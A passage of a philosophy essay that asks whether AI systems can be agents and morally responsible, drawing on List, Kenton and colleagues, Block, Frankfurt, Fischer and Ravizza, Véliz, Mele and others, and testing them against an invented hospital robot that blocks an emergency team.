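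The rival explanation also covers only one machine at a time. Two programs with different code will play differently in many positions, yet both will rescue an attacked queen. We can explain this shared behavior by saying that both are trying to win, but not by giving a separate rule for each program. McCarthy noticed that we can likewise ascribe the same beliefs to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

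It is also risky to rely on what we can practically explain. An AI system that baffles everyone this year may have a simple explanation next year, although the system itself hasn't changed. List can say that only our evidence has changed, which is an advantage of his departure from Dennett. But then the easy explanation of the chess computer would show only that our evidence of agency is weak, and not that agency is absent. (List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, an earlier version of the paper, set a stricter test, which asked whether treating the system as an agent was "explanatorily indispensable".)

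List argues that describing a system's algorithm accurately doesn't make it wrong to describe the system as an agent. It seems better to call the chess computer a very narrow agent, with one goal and beliefs about 64 squares. List accepts that agency can be rich or narrow, and we can't conclude anything about blame from agency this narrow.

In 2025, the philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to a richer case, an agent that uses a large language model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Martela concluded that such agents have "functional free will". List finds this broadly consistent with his own approach but does not claim that current systems have free will. He also dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser form of free will.

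The Minecraft agent has far more to do than a chess computer, and "it is digging because it needs iron for a pickaxe" may predict its next several actions. But the model's training text probably included guides to the game, so the agent could produce a sensible sequence of actions by following one. An investigator could change what a pickaxe requires and see whether the agent starts looking for something else.

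People also dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, since a model may give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. List follows Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times. This evidence comes from looking inside the models, so even List's case for agency does not rest entirely on what machines do.

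### A robot that gives reasons

Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine can be an agent even if its owner knows the whole program and can predict everything it does. (Hooker also published a joint version of the paper with Tae Wan Kim.) The machine is an agent if its behaviour can also be explained by reasons that we can sensibly attribute to it. A mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation, so the mosquito is not an agent. Similarly, hiccuping is not an action, but holding your breath to stop the hiccups is, because you do it for a reason.

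Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until he can apply a coating. Hooker says the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent if they can routinely have exchanges like this. He contrasts this view with that of Dennett, whom he reads as attributing free choice to people because their behaviour has become too complex to explain any other way. Hooker's view also conflicts with List's answer about the chess computer, because for Hooker a good mechanical explanation does not compete with an explanation by reasons.

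The owner can check the robot's explanation without opening the robot. He can ask the mechanic what he advised, see whether the robot also refuses to mop the floor, and have the coating applied to see whether the robot goes back to washing dishes. If it then gives a new excuse, he should doubt the old one. These checks are better evidence than the conversation, particularly now that a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything.

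Hooker's theory is awkward for anyone investigating a harm. He holds that a person who lies merely for convenience has incoherent reasons, since if everyone with those reasons lied, nobody would believe the lies. He argues that incoherent reasons cannot explain behaviour, so unethical behaviour is not action. A robot that lied to its owner for convenience would therefore not have acted, and nobody could hold it responsible for an act. Hooker accepts much of this and suggests that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility.

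### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that doesn't require talking to a system or reading its code. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

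In their worked example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

- If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
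- If it goes left, its chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The mouse should go right. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will also change direction if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. If the experimenter then makes the cheese turn up wherever the mouse goes, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

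A thermostat does worse. Suppose it switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, and it leaves the unit on as the room falls to 16 degrees and then 15. The thermostat is not an agent on this definition, because it keeps responding to the temperature by the same rule even though the rule now has the opposite effect.

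But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished program generally does not.

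The test can distinguish between chess computers that play identically in ordinary games. Suppose we change the rules so that stalemate counts as a win, give two computers the new rules and let each play a thousand practice games. A computer that works out the consequences of whatever rules it receives will start aiming for stalemate, while one with the usual rules built in and no way to learn will keep avoiding it when ahead.

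To run this test, an investigator has to be able to change how the machine's actions affect the world, and the machine needs a way to detect the change and time to adjust. A record of how it behaves now is not nearly enough. A driver whose steering somebody had secretly reversed would also crash at the first bend, but the crash would not show that she lacked goals. Kenton and colleagues say that a completely precise measurement would take infinitely many trials. Their proof that the method finds all the agents and no others also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, and real people and machines don't always do so.

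An observer also has to decide what to include in the system. In one example, a reinforcement learning program has a "critic" that estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" that uses those estimates to choose actions. These count as two agents in a detailed description but as one in a coarser description that is equally accurate. If the observer includes the creation process, she needs the designers' documents or testimony to find out what they would have done differently.

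The Minecraft agent shows that a system can keep adapting after it has been trained. Its language model's weights may be fixed while it plays, but if the agent gets a message that the old pickaxe recipe has failed and then follows a new one, it has adapted without retraining.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would respond sensibly to anything but have no intelligence. (McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956.) Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side is always sensible. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence.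 To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

This machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed, including remarks the judge never actually makes, so trying other inputs would not expose it. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes reflects the cleverness of the programmer who thought of it.

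Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Sensors with limited resolution can deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible sequence of signals and build a robot that behaves just as a person would. Such a robot could also pass the test with the heater, because the list would include a sensible change of behaviour for when the temperature falls after the robot switches the heater on.

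Under Dennett's definition the table is an intentional system, because anyone could predict its replies by asking what Aunt Bertha would say. List can answer that good predictions are misleading evidence here. His condition of causal control helps to explain why, since nothing in the machine functions as a belief or a desire. Only the machine's place in the table changes during the conversation.

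Block uses an example from chess to answer the objection that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so that they are playing each other. His play is brilliant, but once we know the method we stop crediting him with it. Someone who watched both boards would catch Jones without looking inside his head, but nobody could catch the lookup table this way, because the people who thought of its replies finished their work before the conversation began.

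Block rejects another objection, that the intelligence of every computer belongs to its programmers. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it.

A critic can also agree that the table lacks intelligence but attribute this to how it uses language rather than to its inner workings. On this view, the machine is like a man who woos a woman with lines that a friend whispers to him. But the woman hears only the lines, so she has to find out about the friend to learn whose they are. This reply therefore still requires evidence about where the words came from.

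The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge has 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and makes 30 remarks in the hour. The table needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, replies for the last turn alone, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's machine must handle anything the judge can type, so its table would be even larger.

Even if the table will never exist, Block's example gives a strong reason to reject the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, because on that view the table would be intelligent if it did exist. But the table's size matters a great deal to what we can infer about real machines. A machine of ordinary size that copes with an hour of unrestricted questions cannot be looking up whole conversations, so it must be producing its answers by a method that needs less memory. An investigator can infer this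 from the machine's replies and the size of its memory, although she won't know what the method is.

An observer can't rule out a lookup table when the machine faces only a few situations, because the table may be quite small. McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses table would need fewer than 20,000 entries, one for each way to fill the board with noughts, crosses and blanks. A table for the whole of chess would be too large to build, but programmers have computed complete tables for endings with seven or fewer pieces, and chess programs use them. The same computer may therefore compare moves in the middle of a game and look them up at the end. Its opponent can still say that it wants to promote its pawn, and her predictions will be as good as before. She might suspect the change if the computer suddenly began to reply at once, but she would have to look at its files to be sure.

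## A hospital robot: does it respond to reasons?

A chess computer may be an agent, but nobody would blame it for taking a beginner's queen. According to an influential theory of moral responsibility, blame makes sense only if the way an agent decides responds to reasons, including moral ones. An invented case shows how an investigator might look for this capacity in a machine.

A delivery robot is taking clean sheets along a hospital corridor when an emergency team runs towards it with a resuscitation trolley for a patient whose heart has stopped. The robot stops in the middle of the corridor instead of moving into the empty alcove beside it, and the team loses 20 seconds dragging it aside. An engineer later discovers that the robot never issued a command to move, and that the server managing the hospital's robots was updating its maps at the time and would have cancelled any such command.

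The robot could not have got out of the way, so its maker might say that nobody can fault it for staying put.

### The intervener who never acts

This excuse relies on the principle behind Jiang and Naumov's definition, that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued against the principle with a story about two men. Black wants Jones to do something and will go to great lengths to make sure he does it, but would rather keep this hidden. So he waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to choose something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but this hardly seems to excuse him, since Black had no effect on what he did.

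The server is in much the same position as Black. It would have kept the robot where it was but played no part in keeping it there.

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) gives a similar example. A driver steers his car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and that the car would have gone right whatever he did. Fischer says the driver has *guidance control*, because he does guide the car to the right, but lacks *regulative control*, which includes the power to do otherwise. He holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. The driver could at least have tried to turn left, just as the robot could have issued a command that the server would have cancelled. Frankfurt's story is meant to remove even that possibility, because Black would interfere before Jones made a different decision.

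*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common objection to the case of Jones and Black, that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have shown that sign, so he still had a slight alternative, a "flicker of freedom". Fischer answers that this flicker is too slight to matter, because if the sign is just something that might happen to Jones, its possibility cannot make him responsible.

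David Widerker and Robert Kane press the objection further. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, the story assumes determinism, which their side of the debate thinks would excuse him anyway. If it doesn't guarantee his decision, he can still decide otherwise after showing it. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new version of the story to meet such objections. Even some compatibilists are unpersuaded by these stories. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that they give no good reason to abandon the common-sense view that responsibility requires an alternative.

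If Frankfurt is right, Jones's responsibility must depend on how he actually came to act. He reasoned in the ordinary way, but if Black had stepped in, something quite different would have produced the same action. Fischer therefore studies the process, or *mechanism*, that actually operated. What would have happened in other situations still matters because it helps show what that mechanism can do. Cyr and Tognazzini explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* that an agent may be unable to do otherwise while the mechanism behind the action can still respond to reasons.

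### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer worked out the theory with Mark Ravizza in a book published in 1998. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its definitions. An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is "moderately reasons-responsive". This requires two abilities:

- *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to act differently, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral.
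- *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. There must be at least one such situation in which the agent acts differently for that reason.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for 50 dollars. If you would have recognised 5 million dollars as too much, you are receptive to at least one reason not to buy it. But if you would not have recognised 6 million as too much, and cannot explain the difference, something is badly wrong with how you judge prices. The theory rules out cases like this by requiring an understandable pattern in the reasons you recognise.

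Simply adding more reasons wouldn't help. The philosopher Michael McKenna imagines a woman who would refuse to help a man only if he were wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. She would respond to three reasons, but together they make no more sense as grounds for refusing than the hat alone.

The theory requires much less reactivity than receptivity because Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Many critics reject this claim, and Fischer has since said that he could give it up.

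### Eight trials in the corridor

To apply the theory, an investigator puts the robot back in the corridor with its software in the state it was in on the day. She turns off the server's hold on movement, since it played no part in what happened. She then changes the input and gets these invented results:

| Changed input | Reason to move into the alcove | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks the robot to move | She needs the space | Moves |
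| The fire alarm sounds | People need to get out | Moves |
| A visitor in a wheelchair can't get past | She needs to get past | Moves |
| A porter walks towards it with a patient's bed | The patient needs to get past | Moves |
| A porter runs towards it with a patient's bed | The patient urgently needs to get past | Stays |
| The emergency team walks towards it | Another patient needs the team | Moves |
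| The emergency team runs towards it, shouting "Emergency!" | Another patient urgently needs the team | Stays |
| A visitor in a red hat stands by the wall | None | Stays |

The robot moves in five trials. If it moves for the right reason in even one of them, it meets the condition for reactivity.

Receptivity is harder to judge. The robot makes way for a bed pushed at walking pace but not for one pushed at a run, when the patient's need is probably greater. This looks as inconsistent as refusing to pay 5 million dollars for a ticket but agreeing to pay 6 million. But someone running could crash into a robot that is turning, so it may be safer for the robot to stand still.

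The investigator can check this by having the team start further away. If they run at 4 metres per second from 20 metres away, they take 5 seconds to reach the robot, which needs only 3 seconds to clear the corridor. If it still stays put, the risk of a collision doesn't justify staying, and the robot probably freezes whenever anything approaches fast. It is still unclear whether this pattern is regular enough. Fischer and Ravizza say that everyone makes some mistakes and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgement.

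### Blindness to one reason

Todd and Tognazzini argue that a gap in receptivity is a problem for the theory itself. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise Jessica's pain, or anyone else's, as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours as one. It therefore seems unfair to blame him for the slap. But his mechanism is receptive to almost everybody's pain, and in some situations he holds back because of it, so he appears to meet both conditions.

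Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern of recognizing reasons is too odd to count as understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

The robot raises the same problem, because whether it passes the test depends on whether its pattern is understandable. It can pass even when it blocks a running team whose need it may be unable to recognise, and fail even when it blocks a wheelchair user whose need it can recognise. Tony is a strange character, but gaps like his are common in software, so the problem matters more for machines than for people.

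It is hard to believe that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, as Fischer and Ravizza might say. It is more plausible that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise others of that type. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims not to see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect him of being stubborn or lying. But this weaker claim doesn't solve the problem, because Tony might be unable to recognise pain as a reason at all, yet recognise every other type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add the condition that the agent must be able to recognise the reason that was actually present, meaning that there is some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognises it.

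Whether the robot meets this condition depends on how we describe the reason. If the reason was that someone needed to get past, the robot seems to have recognised it when the team walked. If the reason was that a patient might die, the trials provide no evidence that the robot recognised it, because the robot also made way for a visitor who may have been going to the café. To test this, the investigator could send a visitor and the emergency team from opposite ends of the corridor and see whom the robot lets through first. If it always favours whoever is closer, it probably doesn't distinguish an emergency from any other request.

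### Which mechanism operated?

An engineer can hold the robot's mechanism fixed by restoring the same program, memory and random numbers before every run. No experiment on a person could match this, because a porter who had blocked the corridor would remember the first trial during the second and would soon guess what the investigator was looking for.

But an exact copy of the robot may contain more than one mechanism. By "mechanism", Fischer means roughly the *way* an action comes about, and he relies on our intuitions about clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary reasoning and direct stimulation of the brain. Suppose the robot has a planner that chooses routes and makes way for people, and a separate safety circuit that locks the wheels when anything approaches fast. The trials with the wheelchair and the walking porter tested the planner. When the team ran towards the robot,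 the safety circuit, which responds only to speed, took over. The robot's five successes would then be no evidence about the mechanism that blocked the team, and its stop would be more like a blink than a decision. A robot with a single program and a bad rule about fast-moving objects could behave identically in all eight trials, so the investigator would have to look inside to tell the two robots apart.

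What counts as the mechanism is even less clear if a language model does the planning. The robot might consist of the model, a prompt containing the hospital's instructions, and tools such as a map and a link to the paging system that announces emergencies. Suppose the prompt prohibits the robot from leaving its route without permission, and the robot makes way for running teams once an engineer deletes that line. If the prompt is an input, the mechanism stayed the same, and the trial shows that it can respond to an emergency given different instructions. If the prompt is part of the mechanism, the engineer has replaced the mechanism that blocked the team.

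Whether the robot responds to reasons depends on where we divide the system, as with McCarthy and Hayes's automata, and it helps to know whose conduct we are judging. An investigator judging the company that supplied the model can hold the model fixed and try different prompts. If she is judging the hospital, which wrote the prompt, she can compare what the robot does with and without the hospital's instructions. But neither comparison settles which parts make up the robot's own mechanism.

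The robot's tools also make it harder to say whether it responds to reasons. In a reply to Yishai Cohen, Cyr and Tognazzini discuss the plausible idea that whether a person's mechanism responds to reasons depends only on what is inside that person, and not on distant events. A robot that learns about emergencies from a remote paging system will stop making way for them if that system fails. We can reasonably treat this as a lack of information, because the robot would make way again once the messages resumed. But if the paging system also decides which calls are urgent and tells the robot when to move, much of the recognition of reasons happens outside the robot.

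### What the trials leave to inference

Even when we know which mechanism operated, we see only what it did. Let *r*(*x*) be the reasons the mechanism recognises in input *x*, and let *c* be the step that turns those reasons into a command. The robot's output is then *f*(*x*) = *c*(*r*(*x*)). The investigator chooses *x* and observes *f*(*x*) but doesn't see *r*(*x*).

If the robot stays put, it may not have recognised the emergency, or it may have recognised it and failed to act. The difference matters because we blame a porter far more for ignoring an emergency than for not noticing one. The robot's other outputs can help us tell which happened. If it messages the ward that the sheets will be late because of an emergency in the corridor, and still doesn't move, it probably recognised the emergency.

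A change in the robot's behavior is more direct evidence, but the theory requires the robot to act differently *for* the reason in question. The robot may have moved during the fire alarm because of the noise rather than because people needed to get out. To test this, the investigator could play music at the same volume and see whether the robot moves again.

The theory also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. Secret stimulation of the brain could make someone respond well to reasons, but Fischer thinks such a person would not be responsible. He holds that we make a mechanism our own by taking responsibility for acting from it. This involves having certain beliefs about our own agency and its effects in the world, not just saying the right words. In a reply to critics, Fischer and Ravizza suggest that blame and resentment are responses to a quality they call "self-engagement", which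 concerns how the agent sees her own behaviour.

A programmer could easily make the robot display "I take responsibility for the delay". Better evidence would be that it recorded its own stop as the cause of the delay and, without new instructions, began to wait in alcoves when it heard a team coming. Even that might show only that it keeps track of causes and effects. Fischer concedes that many philosophers dislike the subjective part of his theory and says he could manage without it. He would then need another way to decide whose mechanism it is, perhaps by asking who installed it and why.

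In a 2025 paper for AISB, a British society for AI research, Ville Kokko treats responsiveness to reasons as a matter of degree, unlike these all-or-nothing definitions. The better an agent takes all its reasons into account, the more responsive it is. An AI system that only maximises one reward has no other reasons to weigh against that reward. In Kokko's example, an agent's only goal is to reach a flag in the middle of a field. A person with the same task would nearly always abandon it to help someone lying badly injured there.

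A robot whose only goal is to deliver sheets on time has the same limitation as the agent with the flag. Kokko calls these observations very preliminary, but treating responsiveness as a matter of degree fits the corridor results. The investigator can report that the robot responds well to slow traffic and badly to fast traffic, without having to decide whether it passes overall.

### Moral zombies

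Suppose the hospital corrects the fault, and the robot now makes way in all seven trials where it should. According to *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), the robot still wouldn't be responding to moral reasons.

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. Véliz's *moral zombies* behave just as moral agents do, but feel nothing. She imagines a woman who asks one to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie lifts its foot, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's struggle is only an instruction for the robot. The robot has no desire to help and does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz argues that an agent must value things to act for moral reasons, and must be able to feel in order to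 value anything. Since there is no good evidence that algorithms feel, she concludes that they are not moral agents.

Some of Véliz's supporting arguments are weaker. She says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. But a nurse can now explain to a robot run by a language model why the corridor has to stay clear, and the robot may change its plan. Véliz could answer that the nurse's words are just another input, but then the contrast between persuading and programming depends entirely on whether the listener feels anything. She also says that we don't feel moral outrage at algorithms partly because they could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input. But Frankfurt's story suggests that being unable to act otherwise is not in itself an excuse.

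She has a better answer to critics who think that behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one. A programmer can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. If the rule is never to make people cry, the machine won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but situations nobody thought of will still come up. The robot's habit of freezing is such a proxy, since standing still usually keeps people safe. But this objection is about how a machine behaves in unfamiliar situations, which trials can help reveal. Even a machine that felt pain might follow bad rules.

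Véliz worries most that if we blame algorithms, the people who design and run them will escape blame. That risk is a good reason to investigate those people whatever we conclude about the robot, but it has no bearing on whether the robot understands anything.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies by imagining a robot that has every capacity moral agency requires but no consciousness, meaning no subjective experience of any kind. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer way on which he would injure nobody. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, count this as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his decision because of it. (Semler calls this last ability "regulative control", but it is closer to what Fischer calls reactivity.) She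 argues that he could do all this without feeling anything, though he would need to know what injuries are and that they are bad for people.

Semler accepts that feelings often help people notice and act on moral reasons. But people also do the right thing when they feel like doing otherwise, and she sees no reason to think that every moral decision requires feeling.

Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as she has felt some pain. Semler asks what this small amount of experience contributes. Having been sad isn't enough to understand depression, and we can understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus without knowing what its suffering feels like. Semler admits that these examples are weak because everybody in them is conscious. They show that we can understand experiences we haven't had, but not that a being with no experiences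 could understand them. Since no such being exists to test, she claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

Véliz and Semler also disagree about psychopaths, who can discuss morality intelligently but feel no remorse. Véliz argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents, which suggests that intelligence isn't enough for full moral agency. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway. Even if they are not, the cause may be a wider difficulty in governing themselves.

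Semler's account of moral understanding suggests further trials. She adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and applying it to a similar case. The investigator could ask the robot why it should have moved, and then whether it may park in front of a cupboard that holds oxygen cylinders. As with Hooker's household robot, the robot's answers are weaker evidence than its behavior, so the investigator should also check whether it keeps clear of the cupboard. Véliz could accept all the results and still deny that the robot understands, because a moral zombie would pass every trial.

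### Following the rules

We rarely know what other people feel when they do the right thing, but we still hold them responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues from this that we praise and blame people according to whether they can comply with moral norms, whatever their reasons. For example, we tend to praise a helpful colleague without checking whether he was trying to impress us.

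Gogoshin thinks that blame, too, directly affects only behaviour. A man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid in future. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out or hadn't minded, so the resentment is not the moral reason he ignored. Gogoshin concludes that a robot that can reliably follow the moral rules of its surroundings has all the agency our practices require, and is morally responsible. Gogoshin calls acting from moral reasons "moral autonomy", and considers it a higher achievement that many adults may not reach.

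This account is plausible for everyday praise, but less convincing when someone has done harm. If we learn that a porter blocked the corridor because he is deaf and had his back to the team, we stop resenting him. Gogoshin accepts that people ask about reasons after wrongdoing, but says the answers are unreliable and mainly affect punishment. But the porter's excuse removes the blame as well as reducing his punishment.

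Gogoshin's standard also works better for robots that behave well than for those that don't. Before the repair, the robot blocked everyone who ran towards it, so it could not reliably follow the rule about making way for emergencies. It is hard to see how it could then be responsible for breaking that rule. Gogoshin similarly holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires.

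Even a robot that met this standard could not feel guilty, and forgiving it would make little sense. Blaming it would therefore leave what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum", and people might use the robot as a scapegoat. Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take on the obligations of wrongdoers who cannot meet them. Whether or not the robot responds to reasons, the hospital might have to explain the 20-second delay to the patient's family, compensate them if it did harm, and show that its robots now make way for running teams.

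## Two identical agents with different pasts

Suppose engineers build a hospital robot that passes every trial in the corridor, understands why an emergency matters and feels bad about getting in the way. Some philosophers would still refuse to blame it because of how it came to be that way. Fischer's requirement that a mechanism be the agent's own already suggests that an agent's past matters, but the best-known argument for this view starts from a story about two people.

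### Ann and Beth

In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. After years of careful thought, Beth values many things above philosophy and is confident that long days in the office would ruin a rich and varied life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase any competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects critically on her priorities, she reaches the same conclusion Ann would, and she fully approves of her new life.

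Mele judges that Ann is autonomous, meaning roughly that she governs herself, and that Beth is not. Yet if we offered them both a month in Italy, a pay cut or a good argument for taking Sundays off, they would respond in the same way for the same reasons. Examining their minds wouldn't tell them apart either, because both have the same values.

Asking Beth how she spent her weekends last year might reveal her different past, but this would use her as a witness to that past rather than test how she makes decisions now. Brainwashers who can implant values could presumably implant memories as well.

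The argument runs as follows:

1. Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values and capacities, and differ only in how they came to have them.
2. Ann is autonomous in devoting herself to philosophy, and Beth is not.
3. If autonomy depended only on present values and capacities, either both would be autonomous or neither would.
4. So autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its values and capacities.
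5. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
6. So whether an agent is morally responsible depends partly on its history.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, a judgement about one strange case. People who reject the premise think responsibility is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "snapshot" property, like weight or shape, which an object has at a given moment regardless of how it came to have it. People who accept the premise think responsibility is more like being a genuine dollar bill, which depends on who printed the bill, so even a perfect copy can be a forgery.

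### Granting the robot everything

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä applied Mele's argument to machines. They noticed that most arguments against robot responsibility rely on a capacity that responsibility supposedly requires and robots lack. For Véliz this capacity is feeling, and for Robert Sparrow it is suffering, since he argues that we can't hold robots responsible if we can't punish them. Hakli and Mäkelä think this is generally a good strategy, but an engineer can always promise to add the missing capacity to the next model.

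Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant the robot consciousness, emotions and desires about its own desires. It knows the consequences of its actions, and it can reflect on its values and adopt those it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because engineers gave it these capacities and values, which is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to how Ann became who she is. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they take a firmer position, arguing that robots cannot have the required autonomy because they are products of engineering. They add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't share responsibility for what they do together with people.

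If a robot's only problem is that it lacks some capacity, we can test or inspect each new model for it. A better model won't solve the problem if the problem is that somebody engineered the robot's character, because somebody will have engineered the new model's character too.

Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for its engineers to override. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with values she cannot *shed*, meaning get rid of or greatly weaken. Mele calls such values "compelled" if the agent did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's basic goals are compelled. They contrast the robot with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, brings him up to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli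 and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could change its basic goals in this way.

This makes their argument depend on a capacity after all. If the trouble is that the robot cannot shed its goals, an engineer can promise to build one that can. Mele imagined such an agent, Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, he sees no reason she couldn't be autonomous from her first moment. We could test for this ability, at least partly, by giving the robot excellent reasons to abandon a goal and watching what it does.

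Mele's recent work gives Hakli and Mäkelä less support than his 1995 book does. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele defends a condition under which manipulation excuses someone. Roughly, the person had values for years that ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and was responsible for having those values. Manipulators then suddenly replaced them without the person's consent, and the action came from the new values. None of this is true of a newly built robot, so this condition doesn't excuse it, though that doesn't make the robot responsible. Mele says he is agnostic about agents who have no past.

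If a software update reversed the priorities of a robot that had been in service for ten years, that would be more like what happened to Beth than building the robot was. Even then, Mele's condition would apply only if the robot had been responsible for its old priorities.

### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design works like covert manipulation. Like Frankfurt, he accepts that a person can be responsible even if somebody has secretly blocked their alternatives. But he holds that Y is not responsible for hurting Z if X has tampered with Y's beliefs and desires so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else.

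Courtenage thinks designers do the same to machines. People build machines to achieve their own goals, and they can rely on a machine only if its design determines what it seeks and how it chooses. A system that sorts faces by whether the person may be lying cannot add a category for faces it likes, or stop because it disagrees with the method. Courtenage concludes that design permanently excuses machines from responsibility. He also rejects any test of responsibility based only on observable behaviour, such as the one he attributes to List, because it cannot detect covert manipulation.

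Companies also have designs, such as charters, policies and voting rules, but Courtenage wants to keep the ordinary practice of blaming companies. He argues that a company contains people whose wills its design does not determine. For example, board members who have come to care about the environment can rewrite the company's articles. The company is therefore only partly manipulated, and Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent from blame. Developers can rewrite a machine's program, but they are not parts of the machine, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

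Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion about groups. They think it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible, because its members control its purpose and actions. Both papers start from the fact that free people run the group, so we can't decide from this fact alone whether to blame the group, its members or both. Courtenage's exception is also hard to apply to a company that lets software make most of its decisions. If one director who could intervene is enough to keep the company responsible, it's not obvious why an engineer who supervises a robot every day shouldn't count as part of a larger responsible agent.

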